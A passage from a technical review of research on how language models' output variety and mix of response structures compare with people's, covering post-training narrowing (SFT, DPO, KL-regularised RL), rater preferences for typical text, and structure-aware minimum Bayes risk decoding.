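3. Write one or two general questions that the segment answers, such as what legacy a person left behind.
4. Find all the sentences in the other text that answer those questions.

Suppose we compare a segment of one text with a segment of another, and the first segment produces two questions. Four sentences in the second text answer the first question, and three of them are in the segment we are comparing. Two sentences answer the second question, and one of them is in that segment. The score in this direction is (3/4 + 1/2)/2 = 0.625. If the score in the other direction is 0.40, QUDsim takes the harmonic mean of the two, which is about 0.49. Two segments match if the scores in both directions are above a threshold.

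Namuduri and colleagues applied this to 90 texts by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and to 10 by people. The models wrote obituaries, short stories and blog posts. The human texts were obituaries from the *New York Times* and stories from Reddit. For half of their texts, the models were given slightly altered versions of the original prompts, to test whether they would keep the same plan when the subject changed.

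In one prompt, the head of NASA has to explain to the incoming president why it is a secret that the Earth is flat. GPT-4o and Gemini both wrote a tense private briefing about the danger of revealing the truth and the burden of hiding it. Gemini used much the same plan when the secret was that the Earth is the centre of the solar system. The human writer instead made the briefing a prank that NASA plays on each new president.

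Models' obituaries of different people followed more similar plans than human journalists' obituaries did. The researchers also compared pairs of texts written for the same prompt and counted the runs of matching segments that appeared in the same order in both. The table gives the average number of runs per pair.

| Pair | Two segments in a row | Three segments in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4o | 1.20 | 0.27 |
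| Gemini and GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Claude and people | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o and people | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Gemini and people | 0.30 | 0.00 |

Models generally had more in common with one another than with people, but Claude shared slightly more two-segment runs with people than with Gemini. The human texts averaged 1,216 words and the models' texts 455, which Namuduri and colleagues acknowledge may account for some of the difference in overlap. The comparisons between models also appear to include the blog posts, which had no human versions and whose detailed prompts left less freedom.

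QUDsim's matches are only moderately reliable. Compared with matches from trained annotators, they had an F1 score of 0.38 out of 1. The best alternative, asking GPT-4o mini to rate the similarity, scored 0.36. The annotators also often disagreed with each other, because it is hard to say which sentences answer a broad question.

The study's more serious limitation for assessing calibration is that it had at most one human text for each prompt, and so no human control. It gives stronger evidence that models reuse plans than that they use any particular plan too often.

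### Sentence, paragraph, list or table?

The studies contain a little incidental evidence on layout. In the reanalysis of time metaphors, 132 of the 750 new responses offered several metaphors, often in a numbered list, although the prompt asked for one. Only five of the 15 models did this, including one that did it in 86 percent of its responses. None of the five OpenAI models did. Models that produce the same river metaphor can therefore still lay out their answers differently.

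The poems show a similar difference. Matthews and Hamilton's prompts were meant to elicit only the poem, but the Ministral models added a title at least 75 percent of the time, while no other model did so more than about 26 percent of the time. People often title their poems too, so we would need human poems written to the same instructions to judge whether either rate is too high or too low.

None of these studies counts how often people and models answer the same instruction with a sentence, a paragraph, a list or a table. To measure how closely models match the mix of layouts people use, a researcher would need many people to answer each instruction in a text box that makes lists and tables easy to create. Otherwise, the result might reflect the effort of formatting more than people's preferences. As with dialogue acts, the human mix may also be a poor target for an assistant.

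### Which findings include a human comparison?

Four of the findings include some comparison with people, but only the census has enough human answers to individual prompts to estimate a mix.

| Finding | Human comparison | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Models agree on one-word answers (Parikh) | First items on students' lists, 20 categories | Students and models had different tasks |
| Models' ideas on creativity tests are alike (刘) | 102 people | Concerns ideas, not structure |
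| Models overuse a few words and rhymes (Matthews and Hamilton) | 1,442 published poems | Much smaller collection, with different forms and topics |
| Models reuse the order of ideas (Namuduri and colleagues) | 10 texts | At most one human text per prompt, and much longer texts |
| Responses to one request have similar embeddings (Jiang and colleagues) | None | High similarity even between different ideas |
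| Most time metaphors mention a river | None | People may favour the river too |
| Models differ in their use of lists and titles | None | Incidental evidence from two kinds of prompt |

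## Where in training does the spread narrow, and why?

Most of the narrowing seems to happen in post-training, but no single stage accounts for it. In the most detailed study so far, one version of a model lost most of its variety while learning from example answers, and another lost a large share later, while learning from preferences. Both losses have a theoretical explanation. Training on text moves a model towards the mix of responses in that text, so its output narrows if the examples are narrow. Training on rewards shifts probability towards higher-scoring responses, and even a small difference in reward can leave the alternatives with little probability.

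### Why predicting text favours the human mix

Developers train a base model to give high probability to the text that actually comes next. They score it by the logarithm of that probability, averaged over the training text. Suppose people choose among kinds of reply with shares p, and the model does so with shares q. The model's expected log score for the choice of kind is

Σ p ln q = −H(p) − KL(p‖q)

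H(p) is the entropy of the human mix, which does not depend on the model. KL(p‖q), the forward divergence, is zero when the model's mix equals the human mix and positive otherwise, so the expected score is highest when the two are equal. For the lab-retreat conversation, a model that matches people scores −1.24 and the over-concentrated model scores −1.67.

Many other objectives lack this property. If developers instead scored a model by how often its choice of act matched a person's, a model that always informed would score 45 percent, while one that reproduced the human mix would score only 32.5 percent.

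The argument holds even though nobody labels dialogue acts during training. The log-probability of a reply is the log-probability of its dialogue act plus the log-probability of its wording given that act, so predicting a mix of acts closer to the one in human replies raises the total on average.

In practice, training may fall short of this ideal. Most contexts appear only once in the training text, followed by a single reply, and a model would score best on any one of them by giving all the probability to that reply. It can learn a mix of replies only by treating many similar contexts alike, so its mix for the lab retreat depends on which other conversations it treats as similar. If it fails to distinguish a question about opening hours from news of a job offer, it will give both the average of two very different human mixes.

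The training text may also come from an unrepresentative group of people. DialoGPT was trained on Reddit, where someone with nothing to add doesn't have to post, so brief acknowledgements are probably rarer than in speech. A model with a perfect log score would reproduce that shortage.

Early and small models match people imperfectly. In Ilia and Aziz's next-word experiment, GPT-2 differed from people more than two groups of people differed from each other. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that outputs can vary either more or less than the target data, depending on the model and dataset.

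### Are base models calibrated over kinds of answer?

Nakkiran and colleagues tested a weaker consequence of log-score training. If a model is 70 percent confident on a group of questions but right on only 60 percent, it could lower its loss by giving less probability to its top answer class on those questions. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over classes of answers exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss. They assume, without a full proof, that pre-training makes all such easy improvements.

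This should hold only when a model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each class of answer. To make "Paris" less likely as a final answer, it has to adjust the probabilities of its opening words. Predicting the answer is easy for a question about a capital city, but for a long calculation the model may have no good estimate until it has finished the working.

The researchers ran over 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of factual questions and two of maths problems. They drew 50 responses to each question at temperature 1 and grouped them by answer.

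- **Base models** were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. Small models did about as well as large ones.
- **Post-trained models** were often miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the base model and a version trained on demonstrations were better calibrated than a version that developers had then trained on preferences.
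- **Reasoning before answering** led to poor calibration in maths. Base models became underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but received too small a share of the responses.

Reasoning therefore made the base models' answers too varied for their accuracy, whereas post-training more often made answers too uniform.

These results don't show that base models match human variety. Each question had one correct answer, so an accurate model should have little spread, and a perfectly accurate one should have none. Replies to the lab-retreat remark would vary even with complete knowledge, because people want different things from the conversation.

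This kind of calibration also averages over questions. In the earlier example of the bank's opening hours and the job news, the model would be perfectly calibrated on its most likely act because its share of informs is right across the two contexts combined, even though that share is wrong in each context.

The main test also measures only the model's confidence in the top class. A model that swapped the human shares of questions and commissives would have the same confidence in informs, so it would pass just as easily.

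Nakkiran and colleagues' definition covers dialogue acts, and it needs only one human reply per context because it averages over contexts. Researchers could therefore use DailyDialog to test whether informs are as common as a model's probabilities imply. This would be an easy, partial test of the inform conjecture, though it could not show whether the mix of dialogue acts is right in any single context.

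### What a reward does to the mix

Post-training often begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. SFT normally uses the log score too, so it trains the model to match the mix of answers in the examples. If 90 percent of the example replies to everyday remarks are informs, a model that learns this mix well will inform about 90 percent of the time, even if its base version matched people.

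Later stages use preferences or rewards. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a separate model to predict which responses people prefer and uses its scores as rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, treats all three as ways of pursuing one objective:

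J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β KL(q‖π)

Here r(y) is the reward for response y, and π is the reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. The penalty discourages the new model q from moving far from π, and β sets its strength. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms gives

J(q) = −β Σ q(y) ln [q(y) / (π(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

Let Z be the sum of π(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses. Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution,

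π*(y) = π(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

and the objective becomes

J(q) = β ln Z − β KL(q‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is highest when q equals π*. The best possible model therefore multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose the reference model has the human mix from the lab-retreat example, and every inform earns 0.2 more reward than any other reply. With β at 0.1, the weight on informs relative to other replies rises by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Their share rises from 0.45 to 0.45 × 7.4 / (0.45 × 7.4 + 0.55), or about 0.86.

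| β | Inform | Question | Directive | Commissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | <0.01 |

The row for 0.1 is almost identical to the over-concentrated model in the lab-retreat table, so a reward that modestly favours informs would be enough to produce the pattern Eikema and colleagues suspected. This doesn't show that real rewards favour informs, and a reward that favoured questions would concentrate responses on questions in the same way.

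GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to argue that losing variety is often the correct solution to the training problem. If two responses are equally likely before training and their rewards differ by 0.1, a β of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, makes the higher-reward response more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. The title is broader than the result, since a larger β can preserve several kinds of response.

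If all responses earn equal rewards, the formula leaves their probabilities the same as in the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues consider this a problem because a rare but correct solution stays rare, and they want all good responses to be about equally likely. For calibration over structure, unchanged probabilities are the right outcome if the reference model already matches people.

The rewards have to be equal for individual replies, though, not just on average for each act. Suppose half of informs get a reward 0.2 higher than the other acts and half get one 0.2 lower. The average reward is the same for every act, but with β at 0.1 the good informs gain far more probability than the bad ones lose, so the share of informs rises from 0.45 to about 0.75. A reward model could therefore narrow the mix without preferring any act on average, because the quality of one act varies more.

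The penalty also protects less than it might seem to. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that with such a penalty, every option that starts with some probability keeps some, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. But in the lab-retreat example with β at 0.01, the three other acts would together keep a probability of about 2.5 in a billion, so users would practically never see one.

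Without any penalty, the best solution gives all the probability to the responses with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe this collapse as unavoidable. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure to collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, and the penalty only counteracts that pressure. These arguments apply to the end point of training, and developers may stop long before a model reaches it.

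### Raters prefer familiar text

The reward itself may favour common responses. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 6,874 pairs of responses from the HelpSteer dataset. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt, and human raters had given them the same score for correctness. The study used two base models to measure how probable, and so how typical, each response was.

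Raters tended to find the more typical response more helpful. A response was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be preferred when its typicality relative to the other response was one standard deviation above the mean rather than one below. The relationship also held across all 28,283 pairs after adjusting for correctness.

To see what this does to training, Zhang and colleagues write the reward as true usefulness plus α ln π(y), where α is the strength of the preference for typical text. Putting this into the optimum gives

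π*(y) ∝ π(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true usefulness / β)

If many replies are equally useful, their relative probabilities depend only on π(y) raised to a power. Any positive α makes that exponent larger than 1, which exaggerates existing differences much as a low sampling temperature does. If the exponent is 2 and wording is equally varied within each act, the share of informs in the lab-retreat example would rise from 0.45 to 0.62.

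However, the preference can favour a less common act. In the earlier example with sixty wordings of an inform and ten of a question, an exponent of 2 would raise the share of questions from 40 to 73 percent, because each wording of a question is more probable than each wording of an inform. Raters who like familiar text may therefore push models towards acts with a few stock phrasings.

The evidence for the preference is good, but its causal role is less certain. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, and clear writing may be more probable. The estimate of α (0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model) uses the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole response. We therefore can't use the estimate in the formula to predict how much a model will narrow.

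Zhang and colleagues also found that base models gave the preferred response a higher probability in 54 to 62 percent of pairs across four other preference datasets. This is weaker evidence about human raters, because GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one dataset and another was a hybrid. They also did not adjust for correctness.

### Thirteen versions of one model

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed a model through its training stages. They used 13 saved versions, or checkpoints, of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whose developers release both the checkpoints and the training data. All of them descend from one base model:

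- **Think** (three checkpoints) learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, then went through DPO and reinforcement learning.
- **Instruct** (three checkpoints) started from the Think model after SFT. It then learned from about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without reasoning, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning.
- **RL-Zero** (six checkpoints) went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with different kinds of reward.

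The researchers drew 16 outputs per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.95. Their 15 tasks covered summaries, code, reasoning, instructions, stories and questions about values. They mainly measured the average distance between the embeddings of outputs for the same prompt, after removing any reasoning text. The table shows how much each stage changed this distance, as a percentage of the base model's.

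| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

The figure of −38 for Instruct is the net result of a fall and a recovery. Instruct started from the Think model after SFT, when variety had already dropped to 38 percent of the base level, and training on the broader examples raised it to 62 percent. The log-score argument predicts this, because SFT moves a model towards whatever examples it receives. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, since retraining an already narrowed model may also have an effect.

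DPO removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think, probably because Think had little left. Findings from other work also differ on which stage narrows the spread. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Liu found SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. It also reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's recurring story pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in that model's post-training data. The stage that narrows the spread most may therefore depend on when the narrow data is introduced.

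RL-Zero kept nearly all the base model's variety, which is surprising because its reinforcement learning had no KL penalty. In theory, training without that penalty should end with the model concentrating extremely on high-reward responses. The most likely explanation is that training changed the model little. On grade-school maths problems, the base model was right 56 percent of the time, the RL-Zero versions 50 to 61 percent, and Think 93 percent. The rewards also had no direct bearing on tasks such as story writing.

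Karouzos and colleagues measured variety in stories with the Vendi score, an effective number of distinct outputs that counts similar ones as partly the same. For 16 stories, the score fell from 6.9 in the base model to 2.6 in both Think and Instruct. A language model acting as judge still preferred the Think and Instruct stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time.

The stories' vocabulary became more varied as their content became more alike, so counting only distinct words would have shown an increase in diversity. For Think, a measure of distinct words and phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

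The spread narrowed less when measured by a contradiction score similar to the one Stasaski and Hearst used. On questions about values, Think's embedding distance fell by 78 percent, but its contradiction score fell only from 1.09 to 1.04. Its answers became much more alike in overall meaning without agreeing much more often. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the remaining contradictions reflected different viewpoints or incoherence.

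### Removing errors or narrowing good answers?

Some loss of variety is desirable. If a base model gives ten different wrong answers to a sum, training should remove them all. To separate this loss from other narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues took six tasks with checkable answers and compared the variety among all outputs with the variety among correct outputs only.

| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct outputs |
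|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable requirements (IFEval) | 83% |
| Three sets of maths problems | 57–64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | Under 10% |

For instructions, therefore, most of the loss of spread came from narrowing among acceptable answers, while for code most of it came from removing errors. The HumanEval figure is uncertain because comparing correct answers requires at least two per problem, and the base model produced at least one in 16 attempts on only about 23 of the 164 problems.

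This split can't be made for stories, summaries or conversation, because no simple check separates good outputs from bad ones. Some of the base model's variety on those tasks may come from incoherent outputs, as it did for DialoGPT.

Karouzos and colleagues also didn't compare any of the models with people. The 38 percent is a share of the base model's variety, not of people's, and RL-Zero's 93 percent could be more variety than people show. Sampling at a temperature of 0.6 also narrowed the base model's output, which makes it a worse stand-in for people. Because the main measure was embedding distance, the study can't show which dialogue acts or layouts disappeared.

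### What remains after post-training

Some of a model's earlier variety survives post-training. Part of the narrowing depends on the chat template, the fixed set of markers for where each turn in a conversation begins and ends. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, gave five post-trained models the same instructions with and without their templates, across nine tasks, at a temperature of 1 and top-p of 0.9.

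Outputs were less varied with the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. For one set of short stories, the average distance between Llama 3 8B's outputs was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. The template also made news articles more uniform in length and number of sentences. There is little other evidence about form.

Yun and colleagues then removed the template piece by piece. Replacing its markers with meaningless ones increased variety only a little, and even plain labels such as "User" and "Assistant" produced less variety than a bare instruction. The template also lowered the entropy of the model's token choices, particularly early in a response. The markers appeared throughout post-training, so they probably trigger the narrower style the model learned there.

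The extra variety without a template may not be useful. A model trained to answer within a template may go off task without one, which would increase the distance between its outputs. Yun and colleagues found that quality depends on using the same format in training and deployment. They had no human responses for comparison, so their results can't show which format brings outputs closer to what people write.

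Turning off the reasoning in the Think models made summaries much more varied, but on most other tasks variety changed little or fell. For one set of news articles, the distance between summaries rose from 0.09 to 0.22, close to the base model's 0.28. The quality of those summaries fell sharply, so the added variety may consist largely of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues, who report these results, nevertheless conclude that turning off the reasoning never restored variety.

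A post-trained model can also describe a distribution correctly but fail to sample from it. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, asked a small Qwen2.5 model to simulate a coin that lands heads 0.5 percent of the time. The model could usually state such distributions correctly, but it gave heads a probability of 68 percent. Larger models without special training were no better at sampling from the distributions they stated. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that models chose the same option more than 94 percent of the time when all options should have been equally likely, and linked this to post-training.

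A model that correctly reports how often people ask questions may still ask them at a very different rate, so testing its knowledge of human replies can't replace sampling the model's own replies.

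## What does a wrong mix of structures do when one response must be chosen?

A wrong mix of structures often doesn't change which response a system chooses. Many decoding rules depend on only part of the mix, such as which kind of response is most common, so a model whose responses inform far more often than people's do can lead to the same choice as one that matches people. The choice is more likely to go wrong if the model's most common kind differs from people's. Some rules favour a compromise between kinds, and then the exact share of each kind can matter too.

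### Three rules for choosing

Highest-probability decoding, also called maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding, returns the single most probable response. Greedy decoding approximates it, as does beam search, which keeps several partial responses at each step instead of one. Because the rule compares individual wordings, its choice depends on both the mix of structures and the number of wordings each structure has. In the earlier example with sixty wordings of an inform and ten of a question, it returned a question even though informs had 60 percent of the probability. It would return an inform only if informs had more than about 86 percent.

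Majority voting samples many responses, groups them by answer and returns the most frequent answer. In open-ended text, nearly every response is different, so there is no majority to count directly, as *ModeX* (2026) points out. *ModeX* instead uses a graph-based method to approximate the most typical response. Grouping replies by dialogue act also makes a vote possible, but if "inform" wins, the system must still choose among the replies labelled "inform".

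Voting among more replies makes the result less random but doesn't correct the model. Suppose 55 percent of a model's replies give information and the rest ask a question. Questions win outright in 23 percent of votes among 30 replies, about 13 percent among 100, and almost none among 1,000. If people would mostly ask a question here, a larger vote matches their choice less often. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that, for problems with a correct answer, the vote likewise converges on the model's most common answer, even if that answer is wrong.

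MBR decoding scores each candidate h by its average utility against responses Y from the model, and picks the candidate with the highest score:

ŷ = argmax over h of E[u(h, Y)]

In practice, a system draws perhaps 30 samples and compares each one with the others. When a sample is used for comparison, researchers call it a pseudo-reference because it stands in for a response written by a person.

The first two rules are special cases of the third. As Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) note in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, highest-probability decoding is MBR with a utility of 1 for identical texts and 0 for all others. Majority voting is MBR with a utility of 1 for any two responses with the same answer and 0 otherwise. The three rules therefore differ in how much utility they assign to responses that are similar but not identical.

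### The mix as a set of weights

Grouping the responses by structure shows how the mix affects MBR:

E[u(h, Y)] = Σ P(y|x) u(h, y), summed over all responses y

= Σ P(s|x) E[u(h, Y) | s], summed over all structures s

The last factor is the average utility of candidate h against responses of kind s. The structure mix gives the weights on these averages. If a candidate has the same average utility against every kind, its score doesn't depend on the mix.

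Suppose almost every reply either informs or asks a question. Two replies with the same act have a similarity of 0.8, and two with different acts have a similarity of 0.4. A compromise candidate gives some information and then asks a question. Its similarity to both kinds is 0.65, and it is too rare to affect the averages. If p is the share of replies that inform, then the average similarity is 0.8p + 0.4(1 − p) for an informing reply, 0.4p + 0.8(1 − p) for a question, and always 0.65 for the compromise.

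| Share of informs | Inform | Question | Compromise | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.65 | Compromise |
| 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.65 | Compromise |
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.65 | Inform |

The compromise is selected when the share of informs is between 37.5 and 62.5 percent. An over-concentrated model can therefore change the choice even if its most common act is the same as people's. If people inform 55 percent of the time and the model does so 90 percent of the time, selection from the human mix gives the compromise, but selection from the model's mix gives an inform.

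This mistake lowers the score by only 0.03, although the total variation distance between the two mixes is 0.35. Against the human mix, an inform scores 0.62 and the compromise scores 0.65. If people informed only 40 percent of the time, the same model would still choose an inform, and the loss would be 0.09.

Now suppose similarities below 0.7 count as zero. The compromise's score drops to zero, and each of the other candidates gets credit only for replies that share its act.

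| Share of informs | Inform | Question | Compromise | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0 | Question |
| 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0 | Inform |
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0 | Inform |

This cut-off always selects the more common act, so the choice is the same whether the model informs 55 or 90 percent of the time. The choice is wrong only if the model favours the wrong act, for instance if it informs 55 percent of the time while people ask questions 60 percent of the time. The ordinary similarity score avoids that error because it selects the compromise under both mixes. The cut-off therefore protects against a model that exaggerates how common the leading act is, but makes the choice more sensitive to which act leads.

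Whether a compromise is a bad reply depends on the context. In the DailyDialog conversations, people often answer a question and ask a new one in the same turn. Eikema and colleagues give a case where a compromise is clearly wrong. A customer complains about a router that keeps losing its connection, and the prompt tells the model either to list steps for fixing it or to draft an email requesting a replacement, but not both. Standard MBR chose a response that did a bit of each. A version that took structure into account chose an email, the most common type of response among the candidates.

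### How well do the samples stand in for people?

MBR aims to choose the response with the highest average utility against human responses, and uses the model's samples because the human distribution is unknown. Ichihara and colleagues prove a limit on what this substitution can cost. With n samples, the loss compared with the best possible choice is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

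3 √(ln(1/δ) / n) + (36/n) √(d ln d) + 2W

Here W is the Wasserstein distance between the human and model distributions, and d is the dimension of the embeddings that the utility function uses. The first two terms shrink as the number of samples n grows, but the last term, which reflects the model's mismatch with people, does not.

The formula is much too loose to predict actual losses. In the two-act example, switching a reply to the other act changes a similarity by at most 0.4, and 35 percent of the replies have to switch, so W is 0.14 if replies with the same act are interchangeable. The last term is then 0.28, while the actual loss is 0.03. With 30 samples, a δ of 0.1 and only four dimensions, the first two terms add up to more than 3, although utilities in this proof cannot exceed 1. The study tested the formula in simulations, but not on real text.

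Some evidence from translation suggests that better stand-ins for human translations lead to better choices. In *On the True Distribution Approximation of Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding*, Ohashi, Honda and colleagues (2024) kept the candidate translations the same and changed only how they sampled the pseudo-references. MBR tended to do better when a human translation looked less unusual among those samples, with rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.94 in four translation directions.

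Each of those correlations is based on only six sampling set-ups, whose quality scores differed by less than one point out of 100. The correlations also depended on how many samples were compared with the human translation. Using the 50 nearest samples gave the correlations above, but using all 100 gave only 0.03 to 0.37. Because the study had only one human translation per sentence, it could not test whether the model had the right mix of translations.

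In all four directions, the best pseudo-references came from a sampler that dropped unlikely tokens, not from plain sampling. So although plain sampling best measures a model's own mix, it is not always the best way to choose a response.

Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws*, offer an explanation of why variety among the pseudo-references helps. They consider the squared error in MBR's estimate of a candidate's quality and split it into two parts:

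error = bias − diversity

Bias is the average squared difference between the candidate's true quality and its score against each pseudo-reference. Diversity is the variance of those scores. The more the scores vary, the more their errors can cancel out.

In the two-act example, a candidate's true quality is its average similarity to people's replies. A candidate that asks a question scores 0.4 against each reply that informs and 0.8 against each reply that asks a question. If people inform 55 percent of the time, its true quality is 0.58.

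| Pseudo-references | Bias | Diversity | Squared error | Estimated quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human mix, 55% inform | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Over-concentrated mix, 90% inform | 0.034 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.44 |

The over-concentrated mix has slightly less bias, but its estimate is worse because most of the errors go in the same direction and no longer cancel out. More diversity isn't always better. In this example, diversity is highest when the model produces equal numbers of informs and questions, whatever mix people produce.

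### How often does standard MBR miss the best reply of its kind?

Eikema and colleagues tested whether MBR picks a reply that is a good example of its own structure. They built 3,000 sets of candidates, divided equally between three types of structure:

- **Dialogue act:** the four DailyDialog acts, in reply to conversations from that dataset.
- **Emotion:** happiness, sadness, fear, anger, surprise and disgust, also in reply to DailyDialog conversations.
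- **Layout:** a single sentence, a paragraph, a list or a table, in response to written instructions.

With 25 responses of every kind from OLMo 2, the sets contain 100 or 150 candidates each, and 350,000 in total.

The main measure is cluster optimality. For each set i, the researchers find the MBR choice ŷᵢ using all the candidates. They then find the MBR choice ŷᵢ⁽ˢ⁾ using only the candidates with structure s. Cluster optimality is the share of the N test sets in which the two are the same response:

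CO = (1/N) Σ 1[ŷᵢ = ŷᵢ⁽ˢ⁾]

The second measure compares whole rankings. It takes the candidates of one kind, ranks them by their average utility against all the samples and then by their average utility against samples of that kind, and computes Spearman's rank correlation ρ between the two rankings:

CORC = (1/N) Σ ρ(Rᵢ, Rᵢ⁽ˢ⁾)

The table shows the results for two standard utility functions. BERTScore, mentioned earlier, measures similarity in meaning, and BLEURT is a neural network trained to score the similarity of sentences.

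| Measure | Utility | Dialogue act | Emotion | Layout | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster optimality | BERTScore | 37% | 33% | 39% | 36.3% |
| | BLEURT | 41% | 51% | 53% | 48.3% |
| Rank correlation | BERTScore | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| | BLEURT | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

Standard MBR therefore missed the best response of its kind more than half the time. It still did much better than random choice, which would pick the best of 25 responses only 4 percent of the time. Each type of structure had 100 test sets, so differences of a few points between the columns mean little.

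The even mix in these sets probably makes the problem look more common than it is in practice. With four equally common acts, replies with the same act as the candidate supply only about a quarter of the weight in its score. If 85 percent of a model's replies were informs, each inform would be scored mostly against other informs, so standard MBR would probably find the best one more often. If models are over-concentrated, this problem affects them less.

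Missing the best reply of a kind may not matter much to a user either. In one conversation, someone learns that a friend is busy this evening. Standard MBR chose "Sure, we can reschedule for another time then", while the best commissive was "Sure, maybe another time then. Let's catch up soon." In another example, which asked for the prime factors of 22, both responses were right, but the standard choice added that 22 isn't prime.

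Cluster optimality also doesn't measure whether a reply performs the right act. The best possible commissive would count as a success even in a conversation where almost everyone would ask a question.

### Making the utility sensitive to structure

Eikema and colleagues propose three changes to MBR, each of which reduces the influence of responses with a different structure:

- **Utility cut-off** replaces every similarity below a threshold with zero, as in the two-act example. The thresholds were 0.918 for BERTScore and 0.512 for BLEURT.
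- **Clustering** groups the candidates by structure and applies MBR only within the largest group. It uses embeddings from a network that the researchers fine-tuned to place responses with the same structure close together.
- **Structure embeddings** multiply each similarity by how close the two responses are in these fine-tuned embeddings. This avoids having to assign every response to one group.

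The next table shows the improvement over standard MBR, averaged over the three types of structure. The figures for cluster optimality are in percentage points.

| Method | Cluster optimality, BERTScore | Cluster optimality, BLEURT | Rank correlation, BERTScore | Rank correlation, BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility cut-off | +11.7 | +5.6 | +0.091 | +0.002 |
| Clustering | +37.3 | +27.7 | +0.382 | +0.320 |
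| Structure embeddings | +38.7 | +29.3 | +0.354 | +0.287 |

Structure embeddings raised average cluster optimality to about 75 percent with BERTScore and 78 percent with BLEURT. The best result for layout was 98 percent, which makes sense because a table is easier to recognise than a commissive (an utterance, such as a promise, that commits the speaker to doing something).

The cut-off had much less effect than in the two-act example, probably because real similarity scores don't separate acts so neatly. Two informs about different subjects can be less similar than an inform and a question about the same subject, and then no single threshold can separate the acts. Eikema and colleagues also tried fine-tuning BERTScore and BLEURT to recognise structure, but the results were poor.

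The fine-tuned embeddings had an advantage in this test because their training data came from the same model, prompt templates and 14 kinds of response as the test data, although the conversations and instructions were different. The clustering result also depends on all the kinds being equally common in the sets, which is unusual. Any difference in size between the groups therefore comes from clustering mistakes. The experiment shows that the method can find a good response within a group, but not that it would choose the right group when a model has a realistic, uneven mix.

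### Results on two benchmarks

Eikema and colleagues also tested the methods on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, two sets of instructions without structure labels. They drew 30 samples per prompt from OLMo 2 and used BERTScore as the utility. A single automatic judge, the 7-billion-parameter model Prometheus, then compared each chosen response with one from an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003 for AlpacaEval and GPT-4o for MT-Bench. The table shows how often OLMo 2's response won.

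| Benchmark | Standard MBR | Cut-off | Clustering | Structure embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 96.5% | 96.1% | 97.0% | 96.1% |
| MT-Bench, first turn only | 76.3% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 78.8% |
| MT-Bench, both turns | 71.3% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 74.4% |

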